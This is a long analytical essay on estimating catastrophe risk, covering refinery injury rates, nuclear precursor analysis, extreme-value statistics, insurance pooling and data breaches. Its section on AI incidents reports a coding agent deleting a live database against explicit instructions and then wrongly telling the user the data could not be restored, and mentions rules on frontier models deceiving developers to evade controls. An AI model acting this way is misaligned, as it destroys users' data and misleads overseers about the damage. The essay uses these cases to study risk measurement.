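Very few injuries come from process accidents, so an injury rate is a poor measure of them. Concawe, a research association of European oil refiners, counted 513 lost-workday injuries in 2021. Only 17, or 3%, were related to process safety events in Tier 1, the industry's category for the most serious releases. In each of the two previous years, the share was 1%.

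If the number of process-related injuries had doubled in 2021, the total would have risen from 513 to 530. Assuming that injuries occur independently, chance alone moves a count of that size by about 23 in a typical year. A doubling would therefore be undetectable in the total for the whole European industry, let alone at a single refinery with perhaps a handful of lost-workday injuries a year.

The injury rate does harm only when managers treat it as more than a measure of slips and falls. In 2003 and 2004, it was the only safety measure in BP's bonus scheme at Texas City. Refinery staff also watched one another work and reported unsafe behaviour, making 48,000 observations in 2004, but this programme did not typically cover process safety. Workers told the Telos Group that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents.

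There is some direct evidence that bonuses shifted attention. In 2003, BP stopped counting the refinery's completion rate for process-safety action items towards bonuses, and the refinery's process safety manager said that the rate had fallen since then. This is one change at one site, and BP was under heavy pressure to cut costs at the time, so the bonus formula may not fully explain the drop.

Cost-cutting probably mattered more than injury rates. Safety made up 10% of the bonus and "cost leadership" 50%. BP had told its refineries to cut costs by 25% in 1999, and it asked for another 25% in 2005. A refinery with the same budget and no injury bonus might also have exploded. The falling injury rate made the cuts look safe, because managers could point to it while maintenance suffered.

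Rewards for a low count also give people a reason not to report. A BP team investigating the March 2004 furnace fire concluded that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes". The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed unreported incidents as a key risk and attributed them to fear of the consequences. Some of the fall in the injury rate may therefore reflect less reporting. A worker who expects blame for a cut hand is also unlikely to report that he overfilled a tower, so the same fear can hide the events managers most need to know about.

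### Evidence from other sites

Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon are famous partly because their injury records were so good, which makes them a poor sample for judging whether injury rates predict disasters. Suppose half of 1,000 refineries have low injury rates and half have high ones, and that over some period two of the low-rate refineries and eight of the high-rate ones explode. The low-rate refineries would have a quarter of the risk, yet a critic could still cite their two explosions as proof that injury rates mislead. The critic could write the same two case studies if eight low-rate refineries and two high-rate ones had exploded. To tell whether low injury rates go with lower risk, we would also need to know about the refineries that did not explode and the disasters at places with bad injury records.

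The Texas City explosion is consistent with the claim that large accidents are proportional to small ones. If that claim is true, a refinery with a third of the average injury rate still has a third of the average risk of disaster. With well over a hundred refineries in the United States, one with a low injury rate will explode from time to time. However, the two disasters refute the stronger belief that a good injury record rules out a catastrophe. BP's executives seem to have held something close to that belief when they decided not to intervene.

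Leaks at the Texas City refinery rose by 52% in two years while the injury rate fell to its lowest level ever, so the two did not move together there. These details are better evidence than the explosion alone.

The Baker Panel also provides some evidence on refineries that had not exploded. It reviewed all five of BP's US refineries, interviewed more than 700 people and sent in technical consultants. BP had significantly improved personal safety, but the panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries. At one of the four besides Texas City, in Whiting, Indiana, a distillation tower was overfilled during a start-up in December 2005, and flames shot out of two furnaces. The sample is still not random, because the panel looked only at BP, and only because of Texas City. The panel also measured process safety by expert judgement rather than by accidents.

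Comparisons between industries support the same conclusion, but more weakly than they seem to. After an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Texas in 1989, OSHA concluded that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual injury measures. The industry plainly has more potential for explosions than furniture making, for example, but this doesn't show whether a refinery with few injuries is safer than one with many. Still, a regulator who picks sites by injury rate will tend to miss refineries, and OSHA relied on injury rates in its general inspections. The Chemical Safety Board found that federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process-safety inspections at oil refineries from 1995 until the Texas City explosion.

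The best test would be to follow many similar plants for years and see whether those with more injuries later had more process accidents. There is little systematic evidence of this kind. Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) note in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* that earlier research on safety culture emphasized personal safety more. Process accidents are also rare at any one plant, and companies long had no common way of counting them. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the industry published a standard for process safety indicators only in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, and companies can report the top two publicly.

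Concawe reported that Tier 1 and Tier 2 process safety events in European refining both rose by more than 20% from 2020 to 2021, while personal safety did not change significantly. This is a rough comparison, because it covers only one pair of years during a pandemic, and industry totals can hide a correlation between the two across individual plants. The study of US mines did compare individual workplaces, but it did not test whether injuries predicted explosions.

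Careless management may produce a weak positive correlation between injuries and process accidents, as it may in the mines, but that correlation would hardly help an insurer or regulator tell which refinery is about to explode. The number of times operators had overfilled the tower would be a far better guide than the number of minor injuries.

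## When small events do predict large ones

Operators had overfilled the Texas City tower in earlier start-ups. Those were small events, but overfilling was also the first step towards the explosion. In general, a minor event is evidence about a catastrophe if it lies on the same causal path and has defeated some of the same barriers. Such events are called precursors. A barrier is anything that can stop the path from continuing, such as an alarm, a relief valve or a person who checks. A cut hand at the refinery is not a precursor to an overflow, because it defeats none of the barriers against one.

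### One pyramid per hazard

The simplest way to apply the condition is to sort incidents by hazard before counting them. The Netherlands has unusually good data for this because analysts there use a database called Storybuilder to code the serious workplace accidents that the Labour Inspectorate investigates. According to RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, the database contains 36 models for accident types such as falls from height and explosions. Each model sets out the barriers against one hazard, and the analysts trace each accident's path through them. By 2018 the database held more than 30,000 occupational accidents and 330 major releases of hazardous substances (Bellamy, 2018, *The use of the STORYBUILDER database*).

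Coding incidents by barrier shows which barriers they usually get past. Among 312 of the major releases, 48% got past the recovery stage because nothing indicated that the process had gone wrong. In another 11%, people's response failed.

A 2015 paper by Bellamy used about 23,000 serious accidents to examine whether small accidents can explain large ones. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) summarises the paper as finding that frequent minor incidents contain information about the causes of severe ones, but only within the same hazard category. For example, a small leak that burns one worker and a large leak that kills ten may both start with an uninspected valve. *Seveso Accident Analysis and Safety Management System* (Vallerotonda, Pirone and colleagues, 2016) adds that Bellamy's finding contradicts the view that personal and process safety are totally unrelated.

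This is good evidence for shared causes within a hazard, but it doesn't give a reliable ratio. RIVM (2012) assumes that Dutch companies report all fatal accidents but states that they leave out some non-fatal ones. A pyramid built from these reports is too narrow at the bottom, so the escalation probability calculated from it is too high.

Yorio and colleagues, at the same US institute as the earlier mine researchers, ran a similar test on 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. After controlling for hours worked, each additional near miss raised the odds of a fatal accident in the following year by 3%. The figures were 2% for an injury with lost or restricted days and 4% for other reportable injuries, while permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect. The earlier study found the reverse for injuries, in that only the disabling ones had a significant effect. The difference may be partly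 because the earlier model included all types of incident at once.

Near misses were the only type with a significant effect in both studies. We should expect this if precursors matter, because the regulator's reporting rules already select for events that can lead to a death, such as roof falls. The effect is still modest, with ten extra near misses raising the odds by about a third.

Reported near misses rose by 67% in the year after a fatal accident, perhaps because miners had become more alert or more willing to report. Yorio and colleagues cite research that found fewer deaths in commercial aviation where people reported more incidents. Sorting incidents by hazard does not correct for these differences in reporting.

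### Event trees

A pyramid for one hazard still gives every incident in a layer the same weight. Nuclear engineers instead use an event tree to estimate how likely each event is to escalate to catastrophe, which here means severe damage to the reactor's core. This diagram starts with an initiating event, such as a power cut, and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

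A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the pumps need power. Here is one path through a much simplified tree, with invented numbers:

| Step towards core damage | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.03 per year |
| The emergency diesel generators fail | 0.01 |
| A steam-driven backup pump fails | 0.05 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.2 |

The product is 3 in a million per year. Suppose the plant loses grid power. If the diesels work, an analyst still includes the usual probability that they fail, so the event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2). If the diesels fail as well, only the last two barriers remain, and the chance is 1 in 100. The second power cut is therefore 100 times as strong a warning as the first, even though nobody was hurt in either.

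The same tree can also estimate the risk from a fault when no emergency occurs. If the diesels are broken for a month and the grid happens to stay up, the plant still faced a chance of core damage during that month of 0.03/12 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1 in 40,000.

### The US precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made such calculations since 1979. A review group had recommended in 1978 that it study precursors, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the next year made the work urgent. The procedure is now as follows, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024):

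1. Plants send the NRC a report on each event of the kinds listed in federal law, including failures of safety functions.
2. The Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports against a checklist, which includes lost grid power and failed emergency cooling. About 85% drop out.
3. An analyst reviews the others, often with a rough worst-case calculation, and looks for other equipment that was out of service at the same time.
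4. For the remaining events, the analyst alters a computer model of that particular plant to match what happened, including what operators could have done to recover, and calculates the probability of core damage. If the reactor had to shut down, this is the probability given that event. If equipment was merely out of service, it is the increase in probability over the time the fault lasted.
5. A probability of at least 1 in a million generally makes the event a precursor, and 1 in 1,000 makes it a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. The plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on the analysis of any precursor.

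The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records that plants issued 165 reports in 2024, of which 24 passed screening. Nine of these were precursors, and an inspection found a tenth that no plant had reported this way.

To estimate how often core damage happens, we can add up the probabilities and divide by the years of operation. Suppose there are ten precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each of which left a 1% chance of core damage. Then

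core damage per reactor-year = (10 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000

The accident record alone could not provide this estimate. If core damage occurs on average once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 reactor-years is 90%. If it occurs once in 100,000, the chance is 99%, so a clean record hardly distinguishes between the two rates. Observing ten precursors does distinguish between them, if the 1% figure is about right.

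The NRC's first two studies used this method on real data. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports 169 precursors for 1969–79 and an estimated rate of severe core damage of 1 in about 430 reactor-years. For 1980–81 there were 58 precursors, and the estimate was 1 in 6,250. The estimated risk fell by a factor of 14 even though the number of precursors per year did not fall, so counting precursors alone would not have shown the improvement. Sattison attributes it to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures, but warns against reading trends into the later reports, because the NRC kept changing its models and selection criteria.

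Precursors also differ greatly in how much risk they contribute. Of the 74 that Hunter lists for 2015 to 2024, two account for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter finds no upward trend over the decade and concludes that the industry's risk management works. That may be true, but ten years is a short time to detect a trend when two events make up most of the total.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when the nozzle came loose. Acidic cooling water had been leaking through the crack, probably for six to eight years, and had eaten a cavity into the vessel's steel head. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only 6.35 mm of stainless steel lining remained at a spot that 165 mm of carbon steel should have protected. The lining held, and there was no accident.

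Later that year the plant's owner found two more faults. After a large leak, emergency pumps have to collect the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building and send it back to the core. Loose paint and other debris could have clogged the sump, and debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) estimates that the plant's condition added 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage in the year before the discovery. The NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors contains no later event.

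Most of the 6 in 1,000 comes from a single path. The analysts gave the head a 3% chance of bursting and causing a large leak within the year, the sump a 20% chance of then failing, and the operators an 80% chance of being unable to recover. The product is 4.8 in 1,000.

On this path, the two faults together were thousands of times more dangerous than either alone. With the normal figure for sump failure, 1 in 20,000, the damaged head gives a risk of 1.5 in a million. A sound head has only a 5 in a million chance of a large leak, so the bad sump alone gives a risk of about 1 in a million. A database that listed the faults as two separate incidents, each with its own severity score, would not show the combined risk.

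### Objections to the method

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for what has already failed, and barriers often fail together. If half of the storms that cut the grid in the simplified tree also flooded the diesels, a storm-related power cut would be 50 times more likely to end in core damage. The clogged sump at Davis-Besse would have disabled both sets of emergency cooling pumps and the building's sprays at once. Analysts can deal with this by giving the shared cause its own branch, as the NRC did with the sump, but only for causes they have thought of.

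Accident paths that nobody has thought of are a more serious problem. Engineers who worried about cracked nozzles at plants like Davis-Besse mainly feared that one would shoot out of the vessel, and the size of the cavity surprised them. Even well-known hazards can be missing from the models. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017, and most of them still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. An estimate based on precursors is therefore likely to be too low, and reactor accidents worldwide have been more frequent than nuclear safety analyses suggested.

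Defenders of precursor programmes can reply that engineers discover missing paths through odd events. Sattison argues that when a noteworthy event doesn't fit anywhere on the tree, the tree may be inadequate. In 1990 the NRC found 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that it could not practically analyse. By 1997 there were no events in the second group. Looking for odd events only helps with paths that produce small events before a catastrophe.

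The probabilities for the remaining barriers are estimates, and some are close to guesses. The 20% for Davis-Besse's sump is the geometric mean of a range that analysts found reasonable, and the 3% for the head depends partly on expert judgement about how the cavity grew. The NRC did not calculate an uncertainty range for the result, but when it varied the assumptions about the sump, the result ranged from about 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10.

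The method replaces one very hard estimate with several easier ones. Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage directly, but a plant can start its diesel generators every month and count the failures. Davis-Besse's owner tested the plant's high-pressure pumps with debris in the water and confirmed that they would fail. Where such tests are impossible, as with the corroded reactor head, the estimate is much less reliable.

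### Which AI incidents are precursors?

For AI, "catastrophe" again means a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. An analyst should call an AI incident a precursor only if they can name a particular catastrophe, describe the steps that lead to it, and identify a barrier on that path that failed in the incident and the barriers that remained. Many incidents fail this test, and others pass it for one catastrophe but not another.

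In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

Two other well-known incidents provide a comparison. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

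| Incident | Barriers that failed | Barriers that held | Possible catastrophe on the same path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted database | The agent's compliance with instructions; its report of the damage | Recovery of the data | An agent destroys critical data or disables infrastructure |
| Invented legal cases | The lawyers' own checks | Opposing lawyers and the judge | A wrong ruling in a very large case |
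| Deepfake video call | Recognition of faces and voices; payment controls | None before the money left | A much larger fraud, or many at once |

Of the three incidents, only the deleted database is evidence about agents that act against instructions. A thousand more invented citations would be a problem for courts, but the checks that failed there don't protect databases. Both incidents involve unreliable language models, but that connection is too loose to support an estimate.

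For an insurer worried about fraud, the Arup case is the strongest precursor. The loss was within about a factor of ten of the threshold, and criminals could repeat the method with a larger payment or at several companies. The case has almost no bearing on the risk from disobedient agents.

The comparison between Lemkin's database and Davis-Besse is limited, because Davis-Besse could have had a meltdown that year, while the database was too small to cause a catastrophe even if every backup had failed. Lemkin's incident is more like a failed test of a diesel generator. It shows that an instruction in plain English can fail as a barrier, and that barrier may also matter at a bank or a power company. Those organisations should have others, such as limits on what an agent can access, human approval for deletions and separate backups. Lemkin's agent had direct access to the live data, and Replit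 announced afterwards that it would separate development databases from live ones.

To turn this into a probability, we would need to know how often agents disobey such instructions, which we can't work out from one failure without knowing how many times they received them. One failure in 100 would make the barrier terrible, while one in 10 million might make agents more reliable than most human employees. We would also need failure rates for the other barriers at organisations where a deletion could be catastrophic. Sattison lists mature risk models among the requirements for a precursor programme, and AI has nothing comparable to the NRC's models of individual plants. For now, we can use the test to sort AI incidents by relevance, but not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

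### What an incident report would have to record

A useful report would list every safeguard on the path and whether it failed, held or was never there. It would name the model and version, describe the agent's instructions and permissions, and explain what stopped the event. It would also record how long any safeguard was out of action, since the Davis-Besse calculation depended on two faults existing at once. Analysts would also need the number of similar tasks that went well, which developers could publish separately. News stories rarely contain much of this. Lemkin's case is unusual because he posted his exchanges with the agent as they happened.

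Nuclear plants have to report a failed safety function whether or not it harmed anyone. The NRC stations inspectors at every plant, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". But plants don't usually have to report the failure of one pump if a second one could do the same job.

AI reporting rules mostly depend on harm instead. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by results such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss falls outside the definition no matter how many barriers failed. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report the chain of events, safeguard failures and relevant data on near misses, which is closer to what a precursor analyst needs. But they only have to report this after a serious incident.

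California's law does cover one kind of near miss, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer could meet these requirements without mentioning which safeguards had held. The deletion of Lemkin's database would probably not have required a report under either the European or the Californian rules.

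## Heavy tails and extreme-value theory

An event tree works only when an analyst can list the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses only the sizes of past events. Engineers use it to decide how high to build flood defences, and it is the main mathematical justification for extending a severity curve beyond the largest recorded loss. Below, "catastrophe" means a loss of $1 billion or more.

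### Two limit theorems

The average of many independent draws tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution the draws come from. Extreme-value theory has similar results for the largest draws.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns block maxima, such as the largest loss in each year. Suppose that losses are independent draws from one distribution. If the largest of n losses, after suitable shifting and rescaling, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution must have the form

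P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the shape.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns excesses over a high threshold u. For the same broad class of distributions, the amount by which a loss X exceeds u comes to follow a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale is now β, and ξ has the same value as for block maxima. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). Analysts often prefer thresholds to block maxima because ten years of data contain only ten annual maxima but perhaps a hundred losses above a threshold.

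The shape parameter ξ determines the type of tail:

| Shape | Type | Tail | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | Power law with α = 1/ξ | Pareto, Burr |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | Approaches an exponential | Normal, lognormal |
| ξ < 0 | Weibull | Stops at a maximum of u − β/ξ | Uniform |

If β is $1 million, the chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than $10 million is 1 in 11 for ξ = 1 and 1 in 22,000 for ξ = 0. For ξ = −0.5 it is zero, because no loss can exceed the threshold by more than $2 million.

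The theorems greatly narrow the choice of curve, which makes extrapolation more than guesswork. But they don't determine ξ, so the analyst has to estimate it from the data.

### Estimating the tail exponent

An analyst who expects a power law has to choose a threshold, estimate α from the losses above it, and check that the estimate doesn't depend much on the threshold.

If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few losses remain. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, warn that a low threshold typically makes the tail look heavier than it is. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of the observations. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend trying many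 thresholds and keeping the one where the fitted power law is closest to the data. On artificial data they designed to make the choice of threshold difficult, they needed about 1,000 observations above the threshold for good results.

The standard estimate of α is the Hill estimator. For n losses x₁ to xₙ above the threshold u, it is

α = n / (ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u))

Suppose there are five losses above $1 million: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to $1 million add up to 5.66, so α is 5/5.66, or 0.88. Without the $20 million loss, α would be 1.5. Five losses are too few for a reliable estimate, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50.

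To check whether the estimate of α is stable, analysts draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate at many thresholds. If the curve has a flat stretch, they take α from there. Chen and Wang give the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta as a good example, where the estimate is stable at about 0.85 once the threshold leaves only the top 5% of fires. The plot for AT&T's share price has no flat stretch, so there is no obvious α to extrapolate with. Clauset and colleagues object that finding a flat stretch by eye is subjective, which is one reason they prefer an automatic rule.

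### How often to expect a $1 billion event

Suppose a record contains 100 events above $1 million in ten years, and that severities follow a power law from there up. A $1 billion event is 1,000 times the threshold, so

$1 billion events per year = 10 × 1,000^(−α)

| α | Events above $10 million in the record | One $1 billion event every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 20 | 13 years |
| 1 | 10 | 100 years |
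| 1.5 | 3 | 3,000 years |

The estimated rate of $1 billion events ranges from high enough to matter this decade to low enough that most insurers would ignore it. Adding 0.1 to the tail exponent α halves the rate, and an error of 0.1 is quite normal when α is estimated from 100 events.

### Power law or lognormal?

The Hill estimator gives a value of α even for data that don't follow a power law, so Clauset and colleagues add two tests.

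The first test checks whether a power law is plausible. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the gap between each dataset and its own fit. If at most 10% of the artificial datasets have a larger gap than the real dataset, the analyst rejects the power law. Passing is weak evidence for a power law when the dataset is small, because lognormal samples of up to 100 observations typically pass too.

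The other is a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the observed data would be under the power law and under another distribution, and checks whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. The main alternatives are the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and the truncated power law, which falls off faster or stops at very large sizes.

Clauset and colleagues applied the tests to 24 datasets that people had thought might follow power laws, including wars, terrorist attacks and blackouts. A power law was plausible for 17, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one. A truncated power law fitted clearly better than a pure one for almost a dozen, including forest fires and earthquakes. They conclude that it is "extremely difficult" to distinguish a lognormal from a power law without a very large dataset.

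This matters little for predicting losses of a size that has already occurred, but a lot for predicting catastrophes. The table compares the α = 1 example with a lognormal that gives the same number of events above $1 million and $10 million.

| Loss greater than | Expected events in ten years, power law | Expected events in ten years, lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 100 | 100 |
| $3 million | 33 | 38 |
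| $10 million | 10 | 10 |
| $30 million | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.3 |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.003 |

Nobody could reliably tell these curves apart with ten years of data. Yet a $1 billion event is expected about once every 3,600 years under the lognormal and once a century under the power law.

The limit theorems don't settle the matter. The lognormal belongs to the ξ = 0 type, so its extreme tail is nothing like a power law. But convergence is very slow, so an analyst may well estimate ξ above zero at any threshold low enough to leave a decent number of events.

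Henderson and colleagues had this problem with their cyber events. The power law passed the plausibility test with a tail exponent of 0.74, but the lognormal and the truncated power law fitted slightly, though not significantly, better. They extrapolated with the pure power law because they wanted a worst case, so their estimate of one $100 billion to $250 billion event every 206 years is closer to a pessimistic estimate than a central one.

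When the data fit more than one curve, Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for a mechanism that would make one of them more likely. Henderson and colleagues point out that networks often produce power laws, and that cyber failures spread through networks of shared suppliers. But they also describe how, during the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had heard about other victims switched off their computers to avoid infection. If people respond like this to every large attack, very large events should be rarer than under a power law.

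### Infinite means and insurance

When α is 1 or less, the mean of a power law is infinite, which has practical consequences for insurers.

In the α = 1 example, events between $1 million and $10 million together cost an average of $23 million a year. Events between $10 million and $100 million are ten times rarer and ten times larger, so they also cost an average of $23 million a year. The same is true of every higher tenfold range, so the total has no limit. With α = 0.7, each range costs twice as much as the one below it. With α = 1.5, each range costs about a third as much as the one below it, so the total is finite.

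For α above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The average of past losses approaches the true mean, but slowly and with sudden jumps. The usual formula for its margin of error does not apply because it requires a finite variance.

If the mean is infinite, the average of past losses does not converge as the record grows. With α at 0.7, a record ten times as long typically has an average loss about 2.7 times as high, even if the process has not changed. An insurer that bases its premiums on past losses will probably make money for years and then lose all of it in one event.

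Estimates of α at or below 1 are surprisingly common. Chen and Wang collect many of them:

| Losses | Estimated α |
| --- | --- |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 |
| Some windstorms | about 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7–1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 |
| Fraud detected in companies | 0.65 |

Operational losses come from causes such as fraud, errors and system failures. The estimate was below 1 for six of the eight business lines, but significantly below 1 for only two.

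Insurance normally works because pooling many independent risks makes the total more predictable. When losses have an infinite mean, pooling can instead make extreme losses more likely. Suppose one insurer holds one whole risk and another holds a 1% share in each of 100 independent risks. In a heavy-tailed pool, an extreme loss almost always comes from a single event. That event must be 100 times larger to cause the second insurer the same loss, which makes it 100^α times rarer, but it can come from any of the 100 risks. The probability of an extreme loss is therefore about 100 × 100^(−α) times as high for the second insurer as for the first.

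With α = 1.5, the factor is 0.1, so pooling cuts the danger by 90%. With α = 0.7, it is about 4, and the insurer would have been safer with one risk. Chen and Wang report a stronger result for independent power-law losses with α of 1 or less, which is that pooling never lowers the probability that the loss exceeds a given amount, large or small.

Regulators usually measure such dangers by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%. For these losses, the value at risk of the pool is higher than the sum of the values for the separate risks, so an insurer's reluctance to cover them may be rational. In one market model that Chen and Wang describe, insurers with infinite-mean risks might swap whole risks but never share them. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin examined the consequences of this higher pooled value at risk for banks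 in a 2006 paper, *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk*.

The obvious reply is that real losses have a ceiling, since nobody can lose more money than exists. With any ceiling, the mean and variance are finite, and pooling works if the pool is large enough. Chen and Wang accept that losses are finite but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that imposing a ceiling can give misleading results. For α = 0.7 and a threshold of $1 million, the choice of ceiling largely determines the average loss:

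| Ceiling | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $16 million |
| $10 billion | $35 million |
| $100 billion | $71 million |
| $1 trillion | $145 million |

An insurer that doesn't know whether the largest possible loss is $10 billion or $1 trillion can't set a fair premium, even though the mean loss is finite in both cases.

A ceiling that the insurer chooses is much more useful. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer knows its largest possible loss on that policy and can safely pool the policy with others, provided they don't all pay out at once. But the limit protects only the insurer, and the victims or the government still bear any loss above it.

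### From near-collisions to crashes

Road safety researchers have extrapolated from minor events to serious ones for decades, and they can check the results. Crashes at any one junction are so rare that it takes years to record enough to tell whether the junction is dangerous, but near-collisions are far more common. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) cites studies going back to 2006 that treat crashes as the extreme cases of near-collisions.

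The usual measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. The researcher records the shortest time in each encounter and reverses the sign, so that closer calls have higher values and a crash has a value of zero. The researcher then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the closest calls, without using any crash data, and uses it to calculate the probability of reaching zero, scaled up to a year.

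Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested a version of this at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the traffic because they wanted a method that could also assess junctions not yet built. They used two simulators, one that moved cars by simple rules and one that used a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. They simulated an hour of morning traffic five times for each junction and compared the crash predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023.

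Near-collisions in the machine-learning simulator predicted crash rates in line with the real ones. The rule-based simulator gave no meaningful predictions, although both simulators had the right amount of traffic. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rules needed to be adjusted for each junction.

The machine-learning model also produced some crashes, but counting them gave poor predictions, probably because its training data contained many close calls and hardly any crashes. Extrapolating from realistic near-collisions worked better than simulating crashes directly. However, the test was small, and crash counts for single junctions over three years are noisy, so moderate errors in the predictions would be hard to detect.

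Even if the method works well for crashes, it is likely to work less well for financial catastrophes. A near-collision is a precursor in the strict sense, since every crash between two vehicles passes through a short time to collision. A crash also lies at a known point on the scale, only a second or so beyond the closest calls, whereas a $1 billion loss may be a hundred times larger than any in the record. Finally, the method doesn't distinguish crashes by severity, so it doesn't estimate how often a crash kills 20 people.

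### Data breaches

Data breaches are probably the closest technological analogue to AI losses. They involve software that changes quickly, attackers who adapt, and a few companies whose failures can affect a large part of the population. Researchers also have many years of public data on the size of breaches, measured by the number of personal records exposed.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated an α of 0.7 ± 0.1 and described the tail as exceptionally stable. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) later found that the tail was growing heavier. Across 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records, α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. The number of such breaches held steady at about 76 a year, so anyone who only counted them would have concluded that the risk wasn't changing.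 Under the 2015 model, one in ten breaches above 50,000 records would exceed 10 million.

They also fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the logarithms of the largest breaches and found a clearly negative ξ, which implies that breach size has a maximum. They put this maximum at about 200 million records in 2015 and expected it to grow by half within five years. But they doubted the estimate, noting that Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users.

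They were right to doubt the estimated maximum. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) lists a breach of 3 billion records at a large web company, 15 times that maximum. The earlier fit had been statistically convincing, with data clustered close to an apparent limit. A maximum estimated from past losses is therefore poor evidence that nothing larger can happen.

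The 2019 paper also separates American breaches by cause. For hacks, α fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, and hacks of more than a million records became 19% more frequent each year. Breaches from lost laptops, accidental disclosures and insider theft showed no clear trend in size. As with workplace accidents, a combined total would obscure the change in hacks. A lognormal and a truncated power law fitted recent hacks equally well, and a pure power law fitted significantly worse.

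Insurers care about money rather than records, and converting records to money can change the tail exponent considerably. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette cite two studies in which the cost of a breach grows more slowly than its size. Cost grew as size to the power 0.76 in the first, which covered moderate breaches, and to the power 0.3 in the second, which included larger ones. If cost grows as size to the power b, the tail exponent for cost is the exponent for size divided by b. An α of 0.35 for records therefore implies an α for cost of about 0.46 under the first study's power and about 1.2 under the second's.

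So the same breaches could have an infinite mean cost or a finite one, depending on a relationship that researchers have measured mainly on smaller breaches. Direct estimates for cyber losses in money fall between the two, at 0.6 to 0.7. Measuring AI incidents by the number of people affected creates the same problem, because a chatbot error that reaches a million users may cost very little per user.

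### What the theorems assume

In their basic form, both theorems assume that losses are independent draws from a single distribution. The second also requires a threshold high enough to be in the tail.

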